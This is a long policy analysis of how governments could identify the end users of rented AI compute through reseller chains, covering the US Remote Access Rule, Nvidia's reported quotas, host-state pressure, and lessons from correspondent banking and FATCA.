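An American law would not resolve conflicts with other countries' laws. USCBC (2024), an association of American companies that do business with China, warned that existing contracts and local privacy laws could prohibit companies from collecting the data and sharing it with the US government. A foreign reseller whose local law prohibits this would have to break either that law or its agreement with the provider.

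CCIA also feared that foreign governments would demand the records resellers had to create, and might adopt similar rules to identify dissidents and journalists. Exempting rentals below a minimum size would remove most of this danger, because dissidents and journalists rarely rent hundreds of GPUs.

Evasion is a stronger objection. SIIA pointed out that users could give false identities, rent through third parties who hid the real owner, or move to providers outside the United States. A minimum size does not prevent this. Users would have less reason to move if a treaty placed the same duty on providers in many countries.

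### The revocation and the proposal's status

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the direct legal basis for the duties on foreign resellers and the reports on AI training. American providers' duty to verify their own foreign customers came from Trump's 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect.

The 2021 order also required Commerce to set out how providers should verify a foreign "lessee or sub-lessee". Commerce might be able to use that wording to justify some rules on resale, but the rules would be meant to stop hackers, not to oversee AI.

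Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The Remote Access Rule now covers some of the same users.

No provider has therefore had to apply the reseller provisions, so there is no data on how many resellers would comply or how many contracts providers would end. The proposal is good evidence of how a state might write such a duty, but not of whether the duty would work.

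### Should the first provider police the chain?

People who favour making the first provider report point to its control over the machines. Commerce would have trouble fining a small reseller in another country, but the American provider can disconnect it the same day. There are also fewer providers to supervise. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposal would affect 25 American companies if none of them sold through American resellers, and up to 1,837 if it counted every telecommunications reseller in the country as a possible seller of cloud services.

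The number of companies the definition covers is uncertain. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that the definition fitted a census category of more than 17,000 companies much better. Most of those companies do web hosting or data processing and would never rent out a GPU cluster. For AI compute, the directory count of 375 direct operators worldwide may be a better starting point, and a minimum rental size would reduce it further.

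The provider's workload is also uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that each provider would need about three weeks of a manager's time and ten hours of a lawyer's to prepare its foreign resellers, and between a day and a week each year to process their reports. But it could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because providers treat that information as a business secret. A provider with 200 resellers would almost certainly need more time than a provider with two.

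Opponents say the provider would have to police companies it doesn't know. BSA objected that providers cannot see inside a reseller's systems and so cannot judge whether it is making a good-faith effort. A can read B's written procedures, but it can't tell from them whether B's staff check anyone's documents. A has even less information about C, with which it has no contract. A also earns rent from B, so it has a financial reason to accept well-written procedures without further questions.

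The other objection is commercial secrecy. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition called customer information "a highly guarded, valuable asset of resellers" and said that resellers would suffer significant harm if they had to share it with their suppliers. In the invented chain, A would learn that X rents 500 more GPUs at its site through C and D. A could offer X the same machines for less, because it would not have to pay B, C or D.

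The objection only partly applies to the 2024 proposal. Resellers would have passed up the chain only the names of the few customers training large models, though those are probably their most valuable customers. A full tenancy report filed through A would add the names of all their other large customers.

Resellers in the large clouds' partner programmes already accept such disclosure, but they sell the cloud provider's service on its behalf. A neocloud that rents a block of GPUs and sells access under its own brand competes with its supplier, so it has much more to lose from disclosure.

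### Filing straight to the state

Resellers could keep their customers' names from A by reporting directly to the state, with a shared reference number to connect the reports. The state would issue a number for B's contract with A. A would report 1,024 GPUs under that number and name B as the customer. B would report its own customers under the same number, and its contracts with C and D would each get a new number. C and D would report X under those numbers.

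Officials could then follow the numbers from A's machines to X. A would receive only a confirmation that every company below it had filed. If the confirmation did not arrive by the deadline, A would have to suspend the machines concerned.

This combines reporting by every company with the first provider's power to cut off any company that doesn't report. A no longer has to decide whether B is acting in good faith, and it doesn't learn who B's customers are. A foreign reseller that the state cannot fine still has a strong reason to file, because it would otherwise lose access to its GPUs.

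The confirmation would prove only that C had filed something. C could invent a customer, and A would have no reason to suspect it. The state would have to check the names itself, and it would need enough staff to handle reports from companies of every size and from many countries. It would also hold the whole industry's customer lists, so a single leak could harm every reseller.

Privacy law could still prevent a foreign reseller from sending names to another country's government. If C's government joined a treaty, C could file with it instead. C's government would then confirm to A's government that C had reported, and would release the names only under agreed conditions.

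A larger gap remains if C never admits that it resells. C could sign its contract with B as an ordinary customer, and B would report C as the end user. The state's reports would then appear complete but name C instead of the actual end user.

### Banning resale without consent

A could deal with hidden resale more directly through its contract with B, which could require B to get A's written consent before renting out the GPUs or giving a login to anyone outside B's company. The contract could also require B to put the same condition in its contracts with C and D. A reseller would then have to identify itself before reselling, and A could disconnect it for breach of contract if it did not.

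The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed something close to this. To narrow the rule, it asked Commerce to count an account as a reseller account only if the provider had expressly authorised the resale. On its own, the change would have rewarded secrecy, because a company that resold without permission would no longer have counted as a reseller. The change makes more sense if the contract also prohibits unauthorised resale.

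A consent clause requires only that A add a paragraph to its contracts and have someone answer requests. It would be most useful with companies that resell only occasionally. The start-up with 200 spare GPUs may never have heard of a reporting rule, but its lawyer would probably read the contract before the start-up signed a sub-lease.

The kind of consent determines what the state would learn. If A approves each of B's customers separately, A learns their names and the secrecy problem returns. If A gives B general permission to resell, the state learns that B is a reseller but not that X is a user. In both cases the state learns this only if A passes the information on, which a private contract does not oblige A to do.

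The clause also gives A power over its competitors. A could refuse consent so that it can sell to B's customers itself, or to make a start-up with a take-or-pay contract keep paying for GPUs it does not need. A state that required consent clauses by law could limit the grounds for refusal, for example by allowing A to refuse only if the reseller had not registered to report.

The clause is still difficult to enforce, because A may not notice a sub-tenant's logins and may never catch a reseller willing to break its contract. But it does raise the reseller's risk, because if A found out, the reseller would lose all its GPUs, including the ones it uses itself.

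A state could make the reference number the condition for consent to a resale. A would only have to confirm that B had a valid number before allowing B to resell, and B would do the same with C and D. A would not have to know whom B planned to supply or decide whether to approve them.

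## Reaching foreign intermediaries through the chips they use

The reference number helps only if some government can make cloud A ask for it. Suppose A's data centre is in Japan, reseller B is in Singapore and reseller C is in Australia. A US law on American cloud providers would apply to none of them. But if A uses Nvidia GPUs, the United States can attach conditions to their sale.

The new Remote Access Rule reaches foreign data centres through the chips they hold, even if no American company is involved in renting out those chips. The 2024 proposal would instead have reached foreign resellers through their accounts with American cloud providers.

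### A licence that depends on the tenants

US export law applies to some goods wherever they are. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips, but the United States claims authority over the chips under its foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out that this claim still applies to AI chips worldwide.

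The Remote Access Rule adds § 744.24 to the export regulations. It requires a licence from anyone who exports AI chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country, knowing that they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP.

A restricted company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS will consider each licence application on its merits, whereas it normally refuses to let restricted companies buy the chips themselves.

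US rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a supplier that knows of the prohibited use can't rely on that exemption here. Building Nvidia's GPUs into servers in another country therefore doesn't exempt them from the rule.

The rule covers both direct and indirect access. According to the explanation BIS published with the rule, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence may be necessary if the data centre serves an unrestricted customer that is "in turn" training AI models for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or providing models to such a company.

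Instead of reselling rented GPUs, a start-up in Singapore might run a model on them and sell the model's answers to a company in Shanghai. A tenancy report would correctly list the start-up as the end user, because its program runs on the chips. But the rule may also require the data centre to find out about the company in Shanghai.

### What counts towards the threshold

BIS states the threshold only in TPP. National Law Review (2026) converted it into numbers of chips.

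| GPU | Approximate TPP | Number needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Four racks of 72 B300s are enough to reach the threshold. That threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP a year that each customer could have bought without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

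It is also far below what frontier training uses. At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The rule adds up a customer's access across "linked data centres", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing the customer's GPUs between two of its buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes linked data centres as sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. But if a restricted company rents 400 H100s from each of two unrelated clouds whose sites are not linked, neither cloud passes the threshold.

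The rule is less clear when two restricted companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site. Their combined 12.7 million TPP would reach the threshold, but neither company reaches it alone. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not clearly settle whether to combine them. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at the site, which suggests that BIS would combine them.

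If BIS doesn't count tenants together, a reseller could fill a data centre with small Chinese tenants without anyone needing a licence. If it does, the data centre's operator needs to know where every tenant's parent company is based, even for tenants with a single server.

### When a new customer counts as a transfer

Suppose A bought its 2,048 H100s for customers in Japan, and the seller needed no licence. A year later, C rents some of them to company X, which turns out to have its headquarters in Shanghai. The chips have not moved, and A still owns them.

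BIS nevertheless treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, which needs its own licence. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the company that possesses the chips must obtain that licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Export controls, which would otherwise end at delivery, can therefore cover the rental of chips.

A seller that ships chips without a licence must also tell the recipient in writing that a later change to a prohibited use needs BIS's permission, and that the recipient should follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. This notice would make it hard for A to claim later that it didn't know about the rule.

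Data centres that already served restricted companies on a significant scale got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying is not enough. The stated penalty is "future export restrictions", which could make it harder for a data centre to buy more chips.

The rule does not define a "significant" amount of compute for this purpose, though WilmerHale think BIS has the 12 million TPP threshold in mind. They also note that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the licence would lift. A data centre operator with one Chinese tenant and three months to get an answer may find it easier to end the contract. If the tenant came through a reseller, the operator may not know that it needs a licence.

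### What a chip seller has to ask

Note 3 to § 744.24 removes most of the protection a seller could once have gained by not asking who used the data centre it supplied. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, the seller must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

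If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, under Note 3 this is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The seller must then resolve the doubt or get a licence before it ships. Selling without doing either is a violation even if nobody proves that a Chinese company used the chips.

This works well against a data centre that refuses to share information. Dell or Supermicro, which build servers with Nvidia's chips, would have a strong reason to refuse the sale, and the data centre would have a strong reason to share its records. BIS does not need to send an inspector to Japan or win the cooperation of a Japanese court.

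But the seller may receive only a description of the checks and their results, not a list of tenants. The seller, a hardware company that has never dealt with the tenants, keeps this information in case BIS asks for it. Note 3 is therefore a record-keeping duty, like most of the 2024 proposal.

### How far down the chain the duty runs

In the invented chain, X rents 800 H100s, all at A's site, from A, reseller C and marketplace D. If X is a Chinese company, A is giving it access to 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold. The table shows who would have to act.

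| Party | What it holds | Duty under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | The chips, until delivery | Examine A's customer checks; get a licence if it knows of a prohibited use |
| Cloud A | The installed chips | Get a licence if it knows that X has access above the threshold |
| Reseller B | A contract with A | Probably none of its own |
| Reseller C and marketplace D | A contract with B | Probably none of their own |
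| Company X | Logins | None to report itself |

The entry for B is uncertain. BIS's explanation places the duty on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". B is neither the owner nor the operator, but it might be the "other party" if giving C's customer access counts as making the transfer.

The law firms mostly read the rule more narrowly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the duty falls on whoever possesses the equipment. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a control on operators of chips at data centres outside the United States. WilmerHale also includes anyone "responsible for" the hardware, which might cover a reseller that rents whole servers and controls everything on them. Under any of these readings, a company that only passes on logins probably wouldn't need to apply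 for a licence.

B could still be liable if it knew that X was over the threshold and hid this from A, because US export law separately prohibits causing or helping someone else's violation. But the US authorities would have to find out and enforce the law against a company in Singapore that may have no assets in the United States. B could also honestly say that it knew nothing about X, which it has never dealt with.

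At the third and fourth links, the duty depends on each company questioning the next. X still has indirect access however many resellers are between it and A, because the rule sets no limit. If C refuses to name its customers, B cannot answer A, and A may be "unable to provide" what its chip seller needs. The presumption of knowledge would then apply to the seller, which could stop supplying A until C named its customers.

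Somebody has to notice the gap first. A might give the seller a file showing that B is a Singapore company with Singapore owners, and the seller might accept it. Note 3 emphasises ownership and control, which would help with a company like Apex, which Alibaba owned, but does little to reveal an independent reseller's customers. And if C falsely claims to use all its GPUs itself, there is no refusal to raise suspicion.

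Lawyers have therefore advised their clients to extend the duty by contract. Katten warn that "an opaque reseller or broker arrangement" could trigger the licence requirement even in an allied country. They recommend contracts that prohibit restricted-country use and resale and include rights to audit the customer and cut it off. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect that some data centres will have to amend their contracts with customers, who may have to do the same with their own customers.

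This is close to the consent clause described earlier, except that the data centre now has its own reason to insist on it. It is still advice from law firms, and it isn't known how widely data centres have followed it.

### Data centres inside the United States

The rule does not cover chips in American data centres, according to National Law Review's reading of its wording. Section 744.24 restricts exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and the regulations define in-country transfers as taking place within a foreign country. Chips that stay in Texas, for example, have not been exported. Note 3 also refers to a "foreign data center".

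A Chinese developer could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Texas through a reseller without triggering this rule, although other restrictions, such as sanctions on that developer, might apply. The same rental in Japan would need a licence. The 2024 proposal had the opposite gap, since it covered American providers and their resellers but not a foreign cloud with its own chips. A state that adopted both would cover much more of the market than either does alone.

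The gap could grow if American companies moved data centre capacity home from abroad, because more chips would then be where the rule does not apply. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mention that President Trump has spoken of restricting these companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

### From the 2023 rule to the Remote Access Rule

The United States took several smaller steps first. In October 2023 it required a licence to export chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, even if they were going to another country, but Chinese companies kept renting capacity abroad.

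A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) required applicants for licences to ship certain less powerful chips to China to list remote end users in certain countries. The recipient also had to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The list was closer to a tenancy report than anything in § 744.24 because applicants had to identify the users themselves. But it covered only those countries and the chips under those licences, and applicants had to rely on what the recipient knew about its users.

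Commerce then issued guidance saying it would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China even when the buyer was a branch abroad, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

By August 2026, a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), which was published after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The government was still trying to identify these tenants three months before it restricted them.

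Congress was considering a more direct route, the Remote Access Security Act. It would let the government control remote access to AI chips through cloud services without having to treat that access as a transfer of the chips. Singh reported in late November 2026, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, that the House of Representatives had passed the bill and the Senate had not. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

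Nvidia has warned its customers that the bill would give the government broad authority over cloud services and could expose providers and their customers to legal action.

### Whether BIS had the authority

The new rule departs from BIS's earlier advice that export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law to control such services. WilmerHale therefore questions whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS relies, authorises everything in the new rule.

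BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". It also contends the 2023 wording "for an entity" always covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute. It has asked companies that broke this requirement to come forward. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them as the discovery of a prohibition that nobody had noticed for three years.

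BIS's legal case is strongest when a chip is sold, because the seller is shipping a physical item and export agencies have always been able to ask what a buyer will do with one. The case is weaker when a data centre has had the chips for a year and only the tenant changes, because the supposed transfer is the supply of a service that BIS used to say it didn't regulate. It would be weakest against a reseller that never had any chips to transfer. If a court struck down the rule for changes of tenant but left it in place for sales, BIS could still make sellers ask questions before each sale, but it would lose its authority over chips already installed.

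The claim about 2023 may also discourage data centres from coming forward. A data centre that applies for a licence has to reveal its Chinese tenants, and if one of them used more than half of the data centre's compute, the application could be evidence of an earlier violation. Katten advise clients to speak to a lawyer before disclosing anything. Some data centres may prefer to end the lease quietly, in which case BIS would never learn who the tenant was.

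### Nvidia's quota and the sellers' cut-off

Nvidia began restricting its customers before the rule came out. In early November 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company wanted cloud partners to provide at least 51 per cent of their services to companies without links to China. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), Nvidia's sales staff communicated the requirement orally, with no written document, and it applied to all customers, not only those in Asia.

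Reports differ on what the 51 per cent measured. ServerNews refers to services, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) refers to revenue, and CNBC described a limit on the share of a customer's GPUs. A cloud that charged Chinese tenants higher prices might therefore meet a limit on GPUs but fail one on revenue.

The figure closely matches the test that BIS says has applied since 2023, under which a Chinese company must not be the main user of a data centre. That may be why Nvidia chose it, although neither Nvidia nor BIS has said so. A percentage quota and a fixed threshold can lead to opposite results. A cloud provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to a Chinese company and meet the quota, even though those chips would total more than six times the new threshold. A provider with 1,000 could rent out 600, which would break the quota but stay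 below 12 million TPP.

After BIS announced the rule, companies that sell Nvidia's chips went much further. They told neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report recounted in Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. The many articles about this cut-off rely on that one CNBC report. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* attributes the warning to two anonymous people and adds that neither Nvidia nor BIS immediately commented.

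If the report is right, the sellers forbid far more than the law does. BIS would allow a Chinese company to rent 700 H100s without a licence, and might license a larger rental. But a seller cannot easily tell whether a neocloud's Chinese share is 11 million TPP or 13 million, particularly when some of it goes through resellers, and it would be blamed for a mistake. As long as other buyers want the chips, refusing every cloud with Chinese customers is cheaper than investigating them.

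CNBC's sources said sellers were already looking for such buyers. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that rents for B300 chips fell by about 7 per cent in a month as Asian clouds began seeking American customers. One would expect such a fall if data centres had lost their Chinese tenants, but it could have other causes.

### Host states and Beijing

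The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has little direct power over resellers B and C. The governments of Singapore and Australia do have direct power over them, so the rule also puts pressure on host states. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Commerce may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status under US export rules, and may put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List.

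Being on the Entity List hurts a company that needs to buy servers, as Megaspeed did. It does less direct harm to a reseller that buys no American hardware, though cautious data centres would probably stop renting to it.

Some countries already face tighter conditions. Shipments of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who the tenants are, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Leon also cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told server makers to pause deliveries to the four South-East Asian countries.

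In the week before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would help officials find missing chips or estimate how busy a site is, but they would not identify the tenants.

Malaysia is well placed to ask for that too, because its own law lets it enter the buildings and question resellers registered in the country. The American threat gives it a reason to find Chinese tenants but not to register the others, since a government that only wants to satisfy Washington could just ban Chinese tenants.

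Leon reports that Beijing has threatened countermeasures but has not said what they would be. It could ban Chinese companies from answering foreign suppliers' questions about ownership. Under Note 3, a customer's failure to answer counts against the seller, so those companies would probably lose their remaining leases.

### Information or exclusion

The rule produces some information about tenants. A data centre that applies for a licence would have to tell BIS about the restricted company it wants to serve, and one that discloses an old violation would have to tell BIS about the company it served.

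Suppliers file the most detailed reports when they use the exemption for commercial recommender systems, software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. The rule does not require a licence if a restricted company uses the compute only for such a system, but the supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it has made. These are most of the entries in a tenancy report, and the supplier files them without being asked. However, Katten note that BIS's explanation seems to require such data centres to get a licence after 90 days anyway, so it is uncertain how many of these reports there will be.

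American companies' data centres in the five countries also generate monthly reports. These describe the chips the supplier delivered and would help count hardware. WilmerHale and Katten mention no requirement to include the tenants.

All this covers only a small part of what a general tenancy report is for. If a Canadian developer rented 10,000 H100s in Japan through two resellers, § 744.24 would require no licence and BIS would receive no report. A seller's file might show that the data centre had checked its customers and found none with a restricted owner. That can satisfy an export-control agency, but it would not help a treaty body enforce a training limit that applied to every country.

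The sellers' cut-off reveals even less about who uses the chips. Under Nvidia's quota, a cloud had to work out its Chinese share and could report 40 per cent without losing its supply. Under the cut-off, a cloud with any Chinese customer loses its supply, so it has a strong reason not to look closely at a reseller with good paperwork, and Chinese companies have a new reason to rent through one. The cut-off may still reduce the compute that Chinese companies get, as intended, while making the remaining rentals harder to see.

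A state could use the same leverage to get tenants' names. It could let sellers supply any data centre that reported all its large tenants, whatever their nationality, and required its resellers to do the same. A data centre could then report a Chinese tenant without losing its chip supply, but would risk its next delivery if it hid any large tenant. The seller would only have to check that the data centre had filed its report, which is easier than judging who owns the data centre's customers.

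That leverage lasts only while the data centre's operator wants more chips from the same source. A company that has all the GPUs it needs, or can buy them from a country outside the scheme, has much less to lose. Few states have this leverage. The United States can set these terms for Nvidia's chips, but most states that might join a treaty export no AI chips and would depend on those that do.

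## What banking, tax and arms-brokering rules show about binding foreign intermediaries

A foreign bank that handles dollars needs an account at an American bank every working day. The United States has used that dependence for more than twenty years to get information about people it cannot reach directly. A reseller of compute depends on its supplier in a similar way, since it has nothing to sell if the supplier disconnects the machines. A chip exporter, by contrast, has less leverage once a data centre has all the chips it needs.

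### Foreign banks with American accounts

A Kenyan bank that wants to send dollars for its customers can open an account at a US bank, which makes the payments. Bankers call this a correspondent account. The US bank has a contract with the Kenyan bank but not with that bank's customers, just as cloud A in the invented chain has a contract with reseller B but not with company X.

US law requires American banks to check the foreign banks for which they hold correspondent accounts. FFIEC's *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions*, part of the handbook for US bank examiners, lists what the US bank must consider, including the foreign bank's business, markets and record on money laundering, the purpose of the account, and the quality of supervision in the foreign bank's home country. The US bank must also review the account periodically to see whether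 the activity matches what the foreign bank told it to expect.

Sometimes the Kenyan bank lets other banks use its American account. Regulators call this a nested account, and it is the closest banking equivalent of a reseller that supplies another reseller. Possible signs of a nested account are payments to countries where the Kenyan bank has no known business, or far more payments than a bank of its size should make.

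The FFIEC states that US regulations impose no general duty on American banks to check a foreign bank's own customers. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, takes the same position in its *Guidance Correspondent Banking Services*. The correspondent bank is supposed to watch the other bank's transactions for changes in risk.

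Stricter rules apply to foreign banks that have an offshore licence, or that are licensed in a country formally designated as uncooperative or as a money-laundering concern. A US bank that holds an account for one of these banks must find out whether other banks use the account through it and, where appropriate, which banks they are. If the foreign bank's customers can use the account themselves, the US bank must also ask who may direct payments and who owns the money. A reseller that gives its customers logins to A's machines is much like a foreign bank that lets its customers use its account, so a compute rule could single out resellers that give direct access.

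### Certificates and the power to close accounts

An American bank must keep records of who owns each foreign bank whose shares are not publicly traded. It must also record the name of a US resident who has agreed to accept legal papers on the foreign bank's behalf. The foreign bank can supply these facts in a certificate, which it renews at least every three years. According to FFIEC's *Prohibition on Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Shell Banks*, the US bank may get the certificate from a central database instead of asking for it again.

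If the certificate doesn't arrive within 30 days of the account's opening, the US bank must close all of that foreign bank's accounts. If the US bank later has reason to doubt the certificate, it must ask for a correction and close the accounts if none arrives within 90 days. It can't reopen them until it has the information.

A cloud provider could hold a similar certificate from each reseller, stating who owns it and whether it supplies other resellers. This would cost little, but a dishonest reseller could sign a false certificate, and the provider would still be safe unless it had reason to be suspicious.

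The Treasury Secretary or the Attorney General may also subpoena records from any foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States. Since 2021, the subpoena can cover any account at the foreign bank that is under investigation, even if no money from it reached America. If the foreign bank refuses and loses in court, the American bank that holds the correspondent account has ten business days after written notice to end the relationship, according to FFIEC's *Summons or Subpoena of Foreign Bank Records*. An American bank that keeps the account open risks a penalty of $25,000 a day. The foreign bank can face a penalty of up to $50,000 a day, according to Clifford Chance's *Enhanced U.S. Subpoena Authority* (2021).

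The American bank is not liable to anyone for closing an account on these grounds. Cloud A would want the same protection, because otherwise reseller B could sue it for breach of contract for obeying an order to disconnect B.

*Obtaining Records from a Foreign Bank* (Cassella, 2019) describes a dispute with three Chinese banks that tested these powers. The FBI was investigating a Chinese company that had served as a front for a North Korean entity involved in nuclear weapons. Two of the banks had branches in the United States, and the third had only a correspondent account. All three told the US government to ask China for the records under the two countries' legal-assistance agreement. The government waited nearly a year and sent two delegations to China about other unanswered requests, then went to court.

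In March 2019 a judge ordered the banks to produce the records, but none complied, according to the contempt order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The judge fined each bank $50,000 a day but suspended the fines while they appealed, and an appeals court upheld her orders that summer. Because of the contempt finding, the third bank could also lose its dollar account, under a provision that had never before come into play against one of China's largest banks, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge holds three Chinese banks in contempt*.

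A large bank can pay a fine of $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. Losing access to dollars would hurt it far more, but Cassella, a former federal prosecutor, writes that American officials treat this kind of subpoena as a last resort and rarely approve one. A threat that would damage a major bank may be too drastic for an ordinary request for records, and so may disconnecting a reseller with hundreds of innocent customers.

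### Names that travel with a payment

FATF's Recommendation 16 handles long payment chains differently, by having the sender's details travel with the payment, so a bank at the end of the chain can see who sent the money without investigating the banks in between. FATF (2025) revised the standard to clarify who must enter the details and who must keep them unchanged. The chain starts with the institution that takes the customer's instruction. For cross-border payments of more than 1,000 dollars or euros between individuals, the message must include a name, address and date of birth.

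There are no results from the revision yet. Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply it, and FATF (2026) was still consulting on guidance in June 2026.

For compute, the information would have to pass in the other direction, from reseller C's contract with company X up to cloud A. The shared reference number described earlier could replace X's name.

### Banks that left instead of checking

Banks can also avoid the cost of checking a foreign bank by closing its account. Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, counted active correspondents using data from SWIFT, the network that carries most cross-border payment messages. The number of correspondents fell by 20 per cent between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. The decline ranged from 12 per cent in Northern America to 30 per cent in Latin America. The number of country pairs with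 any payment traffic fell from 10,800 to 9,800.

Countries that had long had weak controls on money laundering lost 25 percentage points more of their correspondent banks than the average. Countries that FATF repeatedly designated as high-risk lost about 20 points, while a short spell on its list of monitored countries had little or no effect. Offshore centres also lost more than other places, perhaps because banks found it harder to identify their customers.

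These figures support the claim that banks pulled back from risky countries, but not the stronger claim that they abandoned whole regions indiscriminately. Rice and von Peter conclude that the retreat was selective and that a country rarely lost all access. They call their analysis preliminary, and it cannot separate the cost of the rules from the other things that make a country unattractive to banks. In a survey they cite, about 40 per cent of banks gave a change of business strategy as a reason for ending relationships, and about 22 per cent had ended some over compliance and reputation.

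Small places appear to have been most exposed. In 2019, 36 of the 50 territories with the largest losses were new to that list, and most of those 36 were small island states and dependent territories, according to the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. Smets (2025) reported in *Cross-border payments* that the decline continued in every region up to 2022.

Smets also says that the customers who remain face delay and expense because each bank in a payment chain repeats much the same checks. He mentions an experimental system, Project Mandala, in which one institution makes the checks and issues a proof that the others can verify.

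Cloud providers could react as the banks did. A provider that had to investigate every reseller in Indonesia might stop renting to Indonesian resellers, much as Nvidia's sellers reportedly cut off every cloud with Chinese tenants. Honest resellers would lose their supply, and some of their customers would move to providers that check less.

### Withholding tax and qualified intermediaries

Tax authorities have the same problem when a foreign investor holds American shares through a bank abroad. The United States normally taxes the dividends at 30 per cent, but many treaties lower the rate for residents of particular countries. The company paying them cannot tell which rate applies if it sees only the bank's name.

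Since 2001, a foreign bank has been able to become a qualified intermediary by signing an agreement with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The bank identifies its own customers and gives the American payer only totals for each tax rate, so it does not have to name its foreign customers to a payer that may also be its competitor. It must still report American customers to the IRS. At first, outside auditors checked samples of accounts.

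The Swiss bank UBS abused this arrangement. In 2009 it admitted helping American clients hide accounts from the IRS and agreed to pay $780 million. Some clients had put their accounts in the names of offshore companies, which let UBS treat the accounts as foreign. A compute reseller could similarly record a shell company as its end user and pass an audit that checked only whether every rental had a named customer.

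### FATCA and reports through the home government

Congress responded in 2010 with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). Section 1471 of the tax code requires a foreign financial institution to find its American account holders and report their names, addresses, tax numbers and balances each year. It must also look for substantial American owners behind accounts held by foreign companies. An institution that refuses loses 30 per cent of certain payments from the United States, such as dividends.

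The penalty also applies further down the chain. A participating institution must withhold 30 per cent of certain American payments it passes on to a non-participating one. This gives banks with no American business of their own a reason to join, because the institutions that pay them would otherwise deduct the money. An equivalent rule for compute would require B to refuse to serve C unless C was registered.

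Bank secrecy and privacy laws in many countries prohibited these reports, so the United States negotiated agreements with more than 100 jurisdictions. Under Model 1, the more common version, the foreign government changes its law to permit the reports, collects them from its banks and passes the data to the IRS. Under Model 2, banks report directly to the IRS, and the two governments exchange information about customers who do not consent.

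FATCA got nearly every major financial centre to cooperate, but the data were often poor. In 2018 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on the system and still could not match many reports to taxpayers, because tax numbers were missing or invalid. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that some foreign banks had closed Americans' accounts or turned them away as customers, just as correspondent banks had pulled back from risky countries.

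A compute agreement could copy the rule that intermediaries report through their home government, but not the 30 per cent charge. A tax authority loses little if a customer pays the charge and stays anonymous, because it has collected money. A developer renting GPUs could pay the same charge to keep its identity secret, so suppliers would have to refuse to rent to unidentified developers.

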